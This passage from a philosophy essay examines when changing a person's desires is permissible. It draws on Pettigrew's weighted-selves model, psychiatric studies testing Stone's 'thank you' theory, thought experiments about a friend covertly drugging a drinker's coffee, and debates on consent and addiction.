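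Pettigrew's alternative treats a person as something like a committee of past, present and future selves. Each self scores whole lives, and the person chooses between lives by taking a weighted average of the scores from the selves who would exist in each one. The person owes every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, but may favor the present self. In the gloomy case, putting three quarters of the weight on the present self gives parenthood ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120. On his proposal, a nudge is legitimate if these averages favor it both before and after the nudge.

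Suppose that a treatment would change a drinker's values, and that the scores are as follows.

| | Unchanged life | Changed life |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 8 | 4 |
| New values | 3 | 9 |

Either outcome passes a test that looks only for later gratitude, because the drinker prefers the changed life by 9 to 3 with the treatment and the unchanged life by 8 to 4 without it.

Now let *w* be the weight on present values, so that the new values get 1 − *w*. The changed life scores

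4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*.

The unchanged life scores 8 whatever the weight, because the drinker never holds the new values in that life, so the 3 in the table isn't used. Pettigrew does the same in his own examples, where remaining childless keeps its original score at any weighting. The changed life therefore scores higher only if 9 − 5*w* is greater than 8, so *w* must be below 0.2. The drinker would have to give the values they don't yet have more than four times the weight of the values they do have.

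Leaving out the 3 makes a large difference. If we averaged it in, the unchanged life would score 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), and the changed life would score higher whenever *w* was below 0.6. We would then be counting the preferences of the person the treatment would create when judging a life in which that person never exists.

The treatment can also fail under the formula when the drinker is grateful for it afterwards. Suppose they now give a quarter of the weight to their old values and three quarters to their new ones. The changed life scores ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 9 = 7.75, still short of 8. Judging by their present values, the drinker strongly prefers having had the treatment, but it fails on Pettigrew's account.

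The method improves on counting thanks, but it makes a change easier to justify the more enthusiastic the person becomes about it. If the treatment made the drinker so enthusiastic that the new values scored the changed life 30 instead of 9, that life would win at any *w* below about 0.85. Similarly, Pettigrew's reluctant father now scores childlessness 12 and parenthood 8, but would score parenthood 128 after adopting. With three quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood gets 38, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge him. Harman's mother of four suggests a reason to resist, since someone may later passionately prefer a choice that wasn't the better one. Pettigrew could reply that his scores measure how much someone values a life, not how strongly they feel. Even so, the method needs the drinker's old 8 and new 9 to be on the same scale, and it is hard to say what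 would put them there, whether the old and new values belong to two people or to one person at different times.

The helper also has to know the weights. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and how they have chosen before. Someone who says they don't recognize themselves in the person they would become will probably give that person little weight. But many people have never decided how much weight to give. Pettigrew would allow a nudge if there is strong evidence of what they would decide and the resulting weights favor the nudge. If there is no fact about what they would decide, or the weights they would choose count against the nudge, he thinks a government that pushes them is shaping its citizens' ends, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. Their later endorsement doesn't remove that objection. A friend has less power than a government overall, but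 may have at least as much over someone whose coffee they make.

### Must the endorsement be genuine?

Ronald Dworkin, who defended precedent autonomy for people with dementia, also held that nothing can improve a person's life unless that person endorses it. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint. If it is true, much paternalism defeats itself. Forcing someone to pray, for example, doesn't improve their life if they think prayer is worthless.

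A determined paternalist could try to satisfy the constraint by producing the endorsement. Dworkin therefore required endorsement to be genuine, which it isn't when someone has hypnotized, brainwashed or frightened the person into it. He objected to methods that reduce people's ability to reflect on the merits of the change. That test is more useful than asking whether the intervention caused the approval or bypassed reason. Compulsory piano lessons may cause a child to love music but leave the child able to decide that music isn't worth the trouble. Dworkin allowed such compulsion if it is brief and endorsement is likely, partly because a child who never comes to care for music has lost little. A drug that removed a craving could also pass his test if the drinker could still think clearly about what they had given up. Their endorsement would then be genuine, but it wouldn't give the friend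 permission to put the drug in the coffee.

The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson rejects the constraint. He argues that, for certain important mistakes, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. If a man decides that his friendships are worthless, it is hard to believe that they therefore do him no good at all. We could require only that he endorse his life as a whole, but then the constraint would no longer rule out forcing particular improvements on him. Wilkinson also denies that Dworkin's main argument, which appeals to the value of integrity, supports Dworkin's opposition to paternalism.

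His remaining objection is that no version of the constraint gives sensible results for people who change their minds about the value of their lives. Kasachkoff raised much the same difficulty for later consent. If a drinker's view of their sober years keeps changing, a defender of the constraint has to say which view determines whether those years were good for them. Requiring genuine endorsement doesn't help, because the drinker may have thought carefully each time.

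## How often do people thank those who overrode them?

In 1975 Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and medicine at Harvard, proposed what he called the "thank you" theory, which makes later gratitude a test for compulsory psychiatric treatment. According to Peele (1976), in *Mental Health and Law*, a review of Stone's book of the same name, committing someone to hospital is acceptable under this theory if, on recovering their rationality, they would say "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will."

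Stone didn't expect thanks from everyone a hospital detains. According to another reviewer, Robitscher, he required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. The doctor had to ask whether a reasonable person that ill would give up some freedom in that particular hospital for treatment with known results in similar cases. This question concerns hypothetical consent, but the theory's name also implies a prediction that patients who meet these conditions will eventually be grateful.

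Most of the direct evidence on such predictions comes from psychiatry. Psychiatrists openly override many adults' refusals, and the law requires records, so researchers can find the patients later and ask them about it. But the researchers mostly ask about being admitted to hospital, and a hospital stay can calm someone down or end a delusion without changing what they care about. The evidence therefore bears only indirectly on changing people's desires.

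### Changing one's mind about needing hospital

Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, interviewed 104 state hospital patients and spoke to 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted the value of their stay. At discharge, fifteen of these patients, roughly two in five, thought it had helped. They tended to be younger than the others and to have improved more.

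In a larger study, *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge, when none of them was legally required to accept treatment. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in a hospital, 33 (52 percent) now said that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said at admission that they did need it, only 9 changed their minds.

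The 52 percent overstates the support for Stone, because many people who saw no need for hospital had entered voluntarily. Among the doubters admitted involuntarily, 61 percent still believed afterwards that they hadn't needed hospital. Doubters who felt coerced at admission were also less likely to change their minds (20 of 45) than those who didn't (13 of 18).

Patients reported as much coercion as before, rated the admission process as no fairer, and had much the same emotional response to it. Gardner and colleagues argue that patients had really revised their belief about needing hospital, since a general lift in mood should have improved these answers too. The stable answers also count against the "thank you" theory. The researchers saw little evidence that coerced patients became grateful, even when they decided that they had needed treatment. They compare these patients to someone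 unjustly forced through an ordeal, who may think it made them stronger and still not thank the person responsible.

Results were no better for compulsory treatment outside hospital. *Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003) reports on people with severe mental illness who were legally ordered to accept treatment while living in the community. At the end of the study, most did not endorse the benefits of the order. Some didn't think it had helped them keep to their treatment, and others denied that they still needed any. People whose treatment had gone well were about twice as likely to endorse the benefits. The researchers advised clinicians not to count on gratitude when deciding whether to continue an order.

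### Eleven countries

In the largest of these studies, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission. At each follow-up they asked a broader question: "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to ..." Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted anything above 5 as "right".

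By that measure, after one month 55 percent judged their admission right, and after three months 63 percent did. The three-month figure ranged from 46 percent at the Swedish site to 86 percent at the Italian one. The measure slightly overstates disapproval, because it counts the 11 percent who chose exactly 5, the midpoint, at three months as judging their admission wrong. Only about 27 percent scored it below 5.

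Patients' approval of their admission can fall over time. *Peoples perception of their involuntary admission at one year followup* reports interviews with 68 involuntary patients a year after discharge. Before leaving hospital, 72 percent had said their admission was necessary, but a year later 60 percent said so. Over a third had changed their view, most of them to a more negative one. A quarter said the admission was still harming their relationship with a relative and with their psychiatrist.

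### Who is missing from the percentages?

Every figure so far leaves out the people whom researchers couldn't reach or who wouldn't talk to them. Some early samples were also skewed. Beck and Golowka acknowledged that they had inadvertently been more likely to reinterview patients who did well. Kane and colleagues had earlier chosen 35 patients to reinterview because they had objected strongly to their commitment. As Gardner and colleagues point out, extreme opinions tend to soften by the second interview anyway, so some of the apparent change of opinion may have had nothing to do with treatment.

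The figures from Priebe and colleagues allow a rough check on how much dropout could matter. At three months, 63 percent of the 1,497 people who answered, or about 943, said the admission was right. If everyone who didn't answer would have said it was wrong, that share would fall to 41 percent of the 2,326 people who began the study.

| | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed at admission | 2,326 | 2,326 |
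| Answered the question | 1,732 | 1,497 |
| Judged the admission right | about 953 | about 943 |
| Share of those who answered | 55% | 63% |
| Share of all interviewed at admission | 41% | 41% |

On this assumption, the rise from 55 to 63 percent disappears. The number of people who said their admission was right stayed almost the same, while the number answering fell by 235. Dissatisfied patients leaving the study could therefore have produced the rise, even if nobody changed their mind. But some patients may have come to approve of their admission, replacing others who had approved at one month and then dropped out.

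The assumption is surely too pessimistic. Gardner and colleagues lost people mainly because they couldn't find them, and people who have moved aren't necessarily resentful. In both studies, the people who stayed resembled the original group on the characteristics the researchers recorded. If we assume that everyone missing at three months would have approved, the share rises to 76 percent. The true figure for those who began the study therefore lies between 41 and 76 percent.

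Even that range leaves out half of the eligible patients, whom Priebe and colleagues never interviewed. Of these, 826 refused to take part, 771 were too unwell, and 728 had absconded or been discharged before anyone could ask them. Counting all of them as disapproving would lower the three-month share to about 20 percent. That isn't a credible estimate either, but the patients who absconded were probably less grateful than most.

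### Asking people who still depend on the staff

Half of the patients in the European study were still in hospital at the one-month interview. At three months 14 percent were, though the figure at the Bulgarian site was 47 percent. A patient who hopes to go home has a reason to sound appreciative, even to a researcher who promises confidentiality. *Coercion and the Inpatient Treatment Alliance*, a study of 50 patients on locked wards in New York, quotes one who was sure that people "lie about how they're doing so that they can leave." The same study suggests that patients alienated by coercion may avoid later contact and so be missing from follow-up data. If both happen, the interviews will overstate approval, early on because some patients feign it and later because some angry patients are missing.

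The best evidence for Stone's theory may be *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (Owen and colleagues, 2009), which found that most patients who regained decision-making capacity approved of their treatment afterwards, even if doctors had overridden their wishes. Patients who didn't regain capacity were less likely to approve. This fits the theory closely, because Stone was interested in what people would say once they had recovered their rationality.

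But capacity includes appreciating that the medical facts apply to oneself. A recovered patient who insists "I was never ill" may fail that part of the assessment and be counted as not having regained capacity. The group with capacity would then contain fewer people who disagree with their doctors, whether or not the treatment had helped them. How much this inflates approval depends on how strictly the assessors treat such denials. Gratitude after brainwashing raises a similar problem, because we need to know whether the person could have been ungrateful.

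### "I needed it" and "thank you"

Researchers have asked patients whether they needed to be in hospital, whether the stay helped, and whether admitting them was right. A patient can answer yes to some of these questions and no to others, and even one who answers yes to all three may not be grateful.

Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. Some said they had improved, but credited this to good encounters with staff and other patients rather than to the hospitalization itself. None of the nine considered the compulsory stay wholly necessary or an act of care. If researchers had used a questionnaire with only the question "Are you better than when you came in?", they could have counted several of these patients as satisfied.

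Patients with eating disorders also often see treatment as necessary without approving of it. Many participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* later acknowledged that they had needed inpatient or involuntary care, especially for their nutrition, yet viewed inpatient treatment negatively overall. Their case is closer than most to a change of desire, since people with anorexia may want very much not to eat. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a review of the ethical literature, is more hopeful. It cites several papers reporting that many young people are grateful for coercive treatment during recovery, particularly if they have solid relationships with their caregivers and clinicians and understand that the aim was to keep them alive. These patients are young and the treatment may have saved their lives, so their thanks may be weak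 evidence about adults whose lives weren't at risk.

Even plain statements of thanks can be hard to interpret. A participant in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories* said that the forced admission had to happen and called it "fantastic" to get help that way. The same person explained, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" This could be a humble recognition of having been very confused, or deference to other people's opinion.

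Interviews pick up such mixtures better than scales do. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues, 2026) reviews 291 qualitative studies from 1991 to 2025. Of these, 279 reported at least one negative experience of coercion and 167 reported at least one positive experience. For involuntary admission, studies that asked patients afterwards reported positive experiences only slightly more often than studies that asked during the stay. The reviewers suggest that a marked difference would have given the "thank you" theory some tentative support.

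The lack of one is weak evidence against the theory, though. A study in which one patient out of 20 was thankful counts the same in this tally as one in which 19 were, so a large shift in patients' opinions could leave the totals unchanged. Nyttingnes and colleagues warn against using their figures to count patients. But their review makes it very hard to believe that resentment is confined to a few activists, as some professionals have claimed when dismissing patient organizations' criticisms.

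### Could the doctor have known?

The most useful signs in these studies, such as a good outcome or regained capacity, appear only after treatment, so a doctor can't use them when deciding whether to override a patient. Information available at admission helps less. In the European study, men gave scores about 0.8 points higher than women on the 11-point scale, after adjustment for other differences. People who lived with others scored about 0.7 points higher than people who lived alone, and patients with mood disorders about 0.6 points higher than those with schizophrenia. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of patients' scores, a measure of how widely they vary, which was about 3.5 points. The severity of symptoms at admission didn't predict later approval in that study, and in Gardner's it didn't distinguish the doubters who changed their minds from those who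 didn't.

The country where a patient is hospitalized may better predict whether they later approve. Priebe and colleagues compared the countries on seven legal protections for patients, such as requiring a court decision. Germany had all seven and 70 percent approval at three months, while England had one and 54 percent. But Sweden had five protections and the lowest approval. The researchers call their explanations for these differences speculative.

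Stone could reply that many of these patients never met his conditions, perhaps because their hospitals weren't decent or their refusals were competent. That is a fair defense of a theory about good treatment, and Beck and Golowka similarly concluded that compulsory admission should be an option only where high-quality treatment is available. But the defense is useful only if a doctor can check the conditions in advance. If patients' thanks are the only sign that a hospital was decent enough, the doctor can't use the theory to predict whether patients will be thankful.

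A psychiatrist who told every patient in the European study, "In three months you'll think this was right," would have been correct about 63 percent of those who answered. "You'll thank me" is a riskier prediction, since Priebe and colleagues didn't ask about gratitude and Gardner and colleagues found little sign of it among coerced patients. Neither prediction amounts to permission, and a patient's advance request for treatment would have given the psychiatrist a better reason to treat.

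A friend who plans to drug a drinker's coffee can't rely even on the 63 percent figure. Priebe and colleagues excluded people admitted because of intoxication, and their patients were ill enough for hospitals to hold them legally. The patients also knew what had happened to them, whereas the drinker may feel quite differently about the friend after learning what was in the coffee.

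## What makes a requested change different from one nobody requested?

Owen is the drinker whose friend secretly drugged his coffee for a year. Nora also drank too much wine, and her friend gave her the same imaginary drug in the same way. Both lost their craving and most of their fondness for long dinners, and both were glad of the change. The only difference is that Nora had asked for it. She had read about the drug, told her friend what she wanted it to do, and said she would rather have it in her coffee than have to remember a tablet.

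Nora and Owen now want the same things in the same way. Frankfurt's account of identification depends only on how a person's desires fit together at a given time, so it cannot distinguish between them. If Nora's friend acted permissibly and Owen's didn't, the reason must lie in what happened beforehand.

### Testing the possible differences

Nora's friend had permission because Nora agreed to the change, not because she set the aim. If her sister had suggested the aim and Nora had agreed after a week's thought, the friend would have had the same permission. Owen may have had the same aim. But even if he wrote in his diary every January that he wished the craving would go away, his friend had no permission, because wishing for something isn't agreeing that someone else may bring it about, as Weltman's diner showed.

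Nora's request also limited the change to one craving, one drug and one year. A friend who added a second drug to make her dislike parties would exceed those limits. Owen's friend could keep to the same limits out of decency, but the two cases would still differ in who can change the limits. Nora can end the year early, whereas Owen's friend can extend it whenever that seems good for Owen.

Nora also knows what is in the cup and can pour it down the sink. Knowing protects her, because people can't object to something they don't know about. But knowing about a treatment isn't the same as asking for it. A court could explain everything to Owen and still order him to take the drug. Or his friend could announce the plan and leave Owen to buy his own coffee if he objected. If Owen shrugged and drank it, he would probably be consenting, but having to go to a café every morning to avoid the drug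 wouldn't mean he had agreed to the plan.

Nora's request is evidence of what she values, but it seems to matter in some other way too. Ten years of Owen's diaries might be better evidence of his values than one conversation with Nora is of hers. If requests counted only as evidence, someone who had read the diaries could have a stronger case for drugging Owen than for drugging Nora, which is hard to believe.

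The remaining suggestion is that Nora's friend doesn't put their own judgment ahead of hers. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist intrudes on someone's rational agency and substitutes a supposedly better judgment for theirs. Consent removes this objection, even if the helper still believes they know better, because the person's own judgment now supports what the helper does. If the friend had already bought the drug and meant to use it whatever Nora said, she would have good reason to worry about whether the friend would stop when told to, but she would still have given permission.

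Unlike Owen, Nora made a decision about something that was hers to decide. Setting limits, knowing what is happening and being able to stop it matter because they keep the decision hers once the treatment has begun.

### Implanted values

Philosophers who study moral responsibility have also compared people whose desires match but whose histories differ, and many of their examples come from Alfred Mele. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) retells one about Beth, an exceptionally kind woman. While she sleeps, a neurosurgeon gives her many of the desires and values of Chuck, a remorseless murderer. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbor she had previously only found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values, so she endorses it and acts on it.

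It is hard to hold Beth fully responsible, although she did what she wanted and wanted to want it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates a condition meant to explain cases like hers. Somewhat simplified, it holds that a person isn't responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
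3. Recent manipulation, "to which he did not consent" and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed the values and made the action attractive.
4. Because of the change, he can't bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only by drawing on other implanted values.

The third item matters most for Nora and Owen, because it means that someone who asked to be given Chuck's values couldn't use this excuse. According to De Marco, consent makes a difference because the surgeon bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values. Someone who understood and agreed to an intervention would have used those capacities, so the change wouldn't fully bypass them. The drug acts on Nora's brain exactly as it acts on Owen's, but Nora received it as a result of her own reasoning.

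Mele's condition requires only that a person *not* have a certain kind of past. It doesn't require anyone to have asked for their values. That requirement would rule out everyone's first values, since nobody asks for those. Owen's fondness for wine was also his own, though he never requested it.

Mele also denies that a good result makes up for a bad history. He imagines a little rascal named Mike. Manipulators replace Mike's values with kind ones overnight, and the next day he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike morally responsible for this kindness, because it came from values that others implanted without his consent, and he would otherwise have had no chance of acting kindly.

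### Would the person reject how the desire arose?

John Christman, a philosopher who writes about autonomy, considers how a person would react to the history of their own traits. De Marco discusses a test that Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman built from parts of Christman's account. They ask what a competent person would think after reflecting, without distortion and in a variety of conditions, on how a trait really came about. If the person would then feel alienated from the trait and judge that it had no place in an acceptable story of their life, by this test they aren't fully responsible for acting on it.

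Nora passes easily, since she arranged the process herself. Owen passes if he is content to be sober after hearing about the coffee, even if he is furious with his friend, but he fails if his sobriety then feels like somebody else's.

De Marco thinks the test is too easy to pass. His counterexample is Sadie, a generous woman whom manipulators have made miserly. They have also weakened, but not removed, her dislike of having desires implanted. She could still repudiate her miserliness, but on reflection she wouldn't. She therefore passes the test, yet she doesn't seem fully responsible for being miserly. Thanks given after an intervention have the same weakness. De Marco doesn't reject Christman's approach, but he thinks a full account must also consider whether the change bypassed the person's control.

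These theories are about responsibility, and someone can lack responsibility for a change in her values without having been wronged. De Marco borrows Mele's example of an electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle that changes people's values. A woman made miserly by the field would be no more responsible for her miserliness than if a surgeon had caused it, but nobody would have wronged her. Mele's condition doesn't apply to Owen, because his old values never ruled out wanting tea instead of wine. The history of their desires gives Nora a better claim than Owen to be the author of her new ones, but to say what Owen's friend did wrong, we also need to know what the friend took over.

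### Interfering with how someone forms ends

Cholbi answers that question by dividing practical reason into three powers. *Recognition* is the ability to see an option as worth choosing at all. *Discrimination* is the ability to choose among the options a person recognizes. *Satisfaction* is the ability to carry out the choice.

He illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son never to drink. She could try to keep him from ever thinking of drinking as an option, by taking him only to restaurants that don't serve alcohol, changing the channel during advertisements and driving away friends who drink. That would interfere with recognition. Exaggerating the dangers of alcohol would interfere with discrimination. If he had already decided not to drink, hiding a hard-drinking companion's invitation from him would interfere only with satisfaction.

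All three cases involve deception, so Cholbi thinks any difference in how bad they seem must come from the power involved. He considers the censorship worst and the hidden phone call least bad. Whoever controls what the son sees as worth choosing also controls what he can choose and pursue, and so takes over more of his identity as a decision-maker. The censorship also shows the deepest mistrust, since his mother won't risk letting him consider a drink.

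By this ranking, removing Owen's desire for wine is much worse than locking his cupboard. Cholbi adds that, other things being equal, a paternalist must interfere with the least fundamental power that will achieve the purpose. Owen's friend would have to explain why a lock, or just honest advice, wasn't enough.

The ranking covers only how bad an act is *as paternalism*. Cholbi accepts that tying someone to a chair to keep them from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to them about how it tastes, even though the lie interferes with a more fundamental power.

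*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* challenges the ranking with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion that isn't needed to save their life. A hypnotist could either block all the patient's thoughts of transfusions or paralyze the patient to prevent escape. The paper finds the paralysis more repellent, if anything, although it interferes only with satisfaction. But lying helpless during an unwanted procedure is horrifying in itself, and Cholbi already allows other wrongs to affect the overall verdict.

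The same paper's more interesting argument is that if the recovered alcoholic's son drinks for fifty years, he may become so different, and so much worse off, that stopping him now resembles protecting another person. We usually think people may interfere to prevent harm to others. But if the older man counts as someone else, the mother who censors her son is also choosing that other man's ends without asking him. The paper suggests that Cholbi could keep his ranking by allowing the reasons against interfering to weaken as the threat to a future self grows. That might justify Owen's friend in pressing the subject harder than Owen would like, but it doesn't explain why the friend never raised it.

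### "He would have asked"

Owen's friend has a better argument than "it was good for him":

1. On balance, Owen wanted to be rid of the craving.
2. If he had known about the drug, he would have asked for it.
3. His asking would have made it permissible to give it to him.
4. He didn't ask only because he didn't know.
5. So his friend could permissibly give it to him.

This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) defends with qualifications. Enoch begins with two objections. One is that consent someone would have given isn't consent, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. The other is that hypothetical consent adds no reason of its own, because whatever would have led Owen to ask, such as concern for his liver, is already a reason to treat him.

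Enoch answers the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification by comparing it to solubility. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, and if any of them would produce the same effect, the substance's solubility is the best explanation of it. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have agreed to a transfusion out of fear of death, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, because the transfusion may be permissible simply because she would have agreed to it.

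To answer the objection about the medal, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He compares two people who need a transfusion and would refuse it. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to who she is. The other is terrified of needles and may regard the fear as something to overcome. Even if both are unconscious, only her transfusion goes against a deep commitment. Enoch calls this concern *nonalienation*, which is about whether people can live by the commitments they identify with.

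He then describes his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but what he puts on his dinner is for him to decide. He calls this concern *sovereignty*. The fact that someone would have agreed can sometimes satisfy the concern about alienation, but not the one about sovereignty, which requires respecting the decision the person actually makes.

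If Owen hated his craving as the patient hates his fear of needles, removing it might not alienate him from anything he cared about, though losing his love of long dinners might. But the decision was still his. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters less for unconscious patients because they can't decide anything, whereas Owen was awake and able to decide. He didn't know about the drug, but his friend could easily have told him, so Owen's ignorance doesn't excuse the friend for not asking. Enoch isn't sure whether doctors may give the patient a transfusion if he is awake and refusing it, even though it would save his life, and Owen's friend faced no such emergency.

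Even if Owen would have said yes, it doesn't follow that he would accept not being asked. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Someone could easily feel the same way about having their desires changed.

### Helping the "real" Owen

The friend might instead claim to be acting for Owen's true self. *Internal and External Paternalism* offers a way to assess such claims. It describes Mr. R., who is paralyzed from the neck down in a riding accident and asks a few days later to have his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who opposes disconnecting him is paternalistic in an *internal* way, because she judges his request by his own long-held values.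 A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most of society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken is paternalistic in an *external* way, because the doctor judges by other people's values.

Another test in the paper is whether the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating. If Mr. R. could, the intern's paternalism is internal by this test too. If he could accept the standard only after a "nonrational conversion", the paternalism is external, even if the values supposedly belong to his true self.

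Paternalism that is internal in both senses is the easiest kind to justify, but it is still paternalism, and the paper gives no specific justification for using it in medicine or elsewhere. It warns that helpers may be projecting their own values onto someone's "true self". It also argues that helpers who sincerely believe someone could come to agree with them by thinking would avoid undermining that person's ability to think. Keeping the ventilator on for a while leaves Mr. R. free to reconsider, but if he still wants to die after discussing it at length, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values.

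If Owen comes to value sobriety because a drug his friend put in his coffee changed his values, that looks like a nonrational conversion. His friend can't use it to show that Owen would have reached the same view by himself. If Owen could have reached it by thinking, his friend should have talked to him instead.

### When the request itself is faulty

#### Pressure, and requests the helper produces

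If Nora's friend threatens to tell her employer about her drinking unless she asks for the drug, her request gives no permission. Pressure from somebody else doesn't necessarily invalidate her request. Suppose her husband says he will leave unless she stops drinking. He is entitled to leave, and she may reasonably decide to save the marriage.

Giving someone good reasons can also pressure them. Cholbi cites the philosopher George Tsai, who points out that someone can flood another person with reasons while subtly rushing their decision. If Nora's friend did that, the friend should drop the subject for a week and then ask whether Nora still wants the drug. A bribe raises another problem, because money isn't one of the things that make sobriety worth having. If Nora asked for the drug because her friend offered her $1,000, she may have consented, but she has revealed little about what she values.

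The friend might even use one drug to make Nora want to ask for another. That request would be as worthless as consent produced by brainwashing. A request prompted by ordinary persuasion is different, as long as she could consider what her friend said and turn it down.

#### Requests too vague to settle the means

"Help me stop wanting to drink" has several meanings, and "do whatever it takes" has more. A helper who can ask which one the person means should ask. Enoch's example of a composer suggests how to handle small gaps in a request. If she seems to have made a mistake in her score, correcting it may respect her authority over the music. But nobody can claim to respect that authority by changing the score while she insists it isn't a mistake.

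Cholbi advises paternalists to use the least fundamental power, and the same advice is sensible for interpreting vague requests. If Nora's words could mean either a lock or a drug, her friend should start with the lock and ask her about the drug. She can also let someone else choose the method, such as a doctor choosing among several medicines, as long as she knows what kinds of change the medicines might cause.

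#### Changes that spread to other desires

Suppose Nora asks only to lose her craving, but the drug also makes her indifferent to cooking, which she used to love. If her friend warned her about this and she went ahead, her request covers it. If the friend knew and kept quiet, her request doesn't cover it, and she is in Owen's position with regard to cooking. If nobody could have known, the friend did nothing wrong by starting, but must tell her once the change is noticed and let her decide whether to continue.

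Before she starts, Nora could write down what she wants to keep caring about, and her friend could review the list with her every month. Waiting for her to complain isn't enough, because people who have lost interest in cooking may not miss it.

#### Asking not to notice

Some people may want to be manipulated without knowing when or how, perhaps because they expect to resist if they notice. A request can make a difference even then. In Cholbi's example, a mother hides a phone call from her son. If the son had told her, "When he calls, don't tell me," she would be doing what he asked by keeping quiet. Cholbi says that consent removes the charge of paternalism but may leave others, such as manipulation or deception. Those charges seem weak here, since the son would know that she won't mention some calls.

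Asking someone to change your desires without your noticing is riskier than asking them to do it openly, because you give up the chance to object while the change is happening. You can keep some control by agreeing on dates, ruling out certain methods, and choosing a question that the helper must always answer truthfully, such as "Are you doing it now?" If the helper lies when you ask, they take away your only remaining way to stop them.

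### What a request has to contain

A request covers a change in someone's desires only if the person is able to consent, is free to refuse, and has made these things clear:

- which desire the helper may change, and whether to weaken it or remove it
- who may do it, and by what methods
- which known effects on their other desires they accept
- how long it may go on, and how they can stop it

Nora could put all this in a short note to her friend: "Please put this drug in my coffee until June, to get rid of my craving for wine. I know I may enjoy our dinners less. Ask me every month if I want to go on, and stop whenever I say so."

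Smaller requests need less detail. If Nora asks a friend to keep the cupboard locked until Sunday, she hardly needs to explain further, because on Sunday she will still have the values she had when she asked, and can complain if her friend misunderstood. If she asks someone to change how much she values wine, she should be much more explicit, because afterwards she may not care about whatever she forgot to mention.

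## Can a person with an addiction validly ask to lose a craving?

Nora's note gives her friend permission only if Nora can consent, and some ethicists doubt that people with addictions can consent to anything involving their drug. This doubt comes from a debate about clinical trials that give heroin to people dependent on it. Someone who joins such a trial is asking for the drug, whereas Nora is asking to stop wanting hers, so the arguments may not apply to her in the same way.

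### Consenting to heroin

Louis Charland, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision-making capacity, argued that researchers shouldn't presume that people dependent on heroin can consent to receiving it. Craigie and Davies (2018), in *Problems of Control*, and Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, both summarize his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People can consent to a treatment only if they can weigh its risks and benefits.
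2. Dependence on heroin is a compulsion that replaces a person's stable values with an inflated concern for the drug.
3. So someone dependent on heroin will overestimate the benefits of a trial that offers it.
4. So researchers should presume that this person can't consent, instead of presuming, as usual, that they can.

In *Addiction and autonomy*, Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reject the second premise. They argue that only an irresistible force deprives someone of an autonomous choice, and that the desire for heroin is resistible because people dependent on it can hold off when they have a strong enough incentive. In their view, a craving is an ordinary appetite and presumably as authentic as any other. They add that people are likely to be sober when they approach researchers, and that offering them a place in a trial doesn't coerce them, since they can decline and carry on as before.

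The two sides partly disagree about what "compulsion" means. Craigie and Davies note that English courts have often found people with severe anorexia unable to decide about treatment because of a compulsion not to eat. The judges found that fear of gaining weight badly distorted how these patients weighed the risks, not that they had no choice, and in that sense a person can choose to drink and still be compelled.

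Krieger thinks both sides misdescribe addiction. A man who injects the sedative xylazine despite the severe wounds it causes still wants to keep his leg, so he hasn't lost his old values. But his control over his drug use is unreliable in a way that ordinary appetites don't explain. Krieger argues that addiction impairs a person's choice between using and not using, but not their choice between two supplies of the drug. For example, addiction doesn't bias the choice between a small bag of strong heroin and a large bag of weak heroin that contain the same amount of the drug. It doesn't bias the choice between prescribed and street heroin either, so people can consent to the prescription.

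### A request against the drug

Krieger's argument doesn't help Nora, because she is choosing between drinking and not drinking, which is the choice that addiction impairs. But the impairment biases her toward drinking. *The Addict in Us all* describes how a craving draws attention to the drug's most attractive features, so that people give those features too much weight when they decide what to do. Someone who still asks to lose the craving does so despite that bias.

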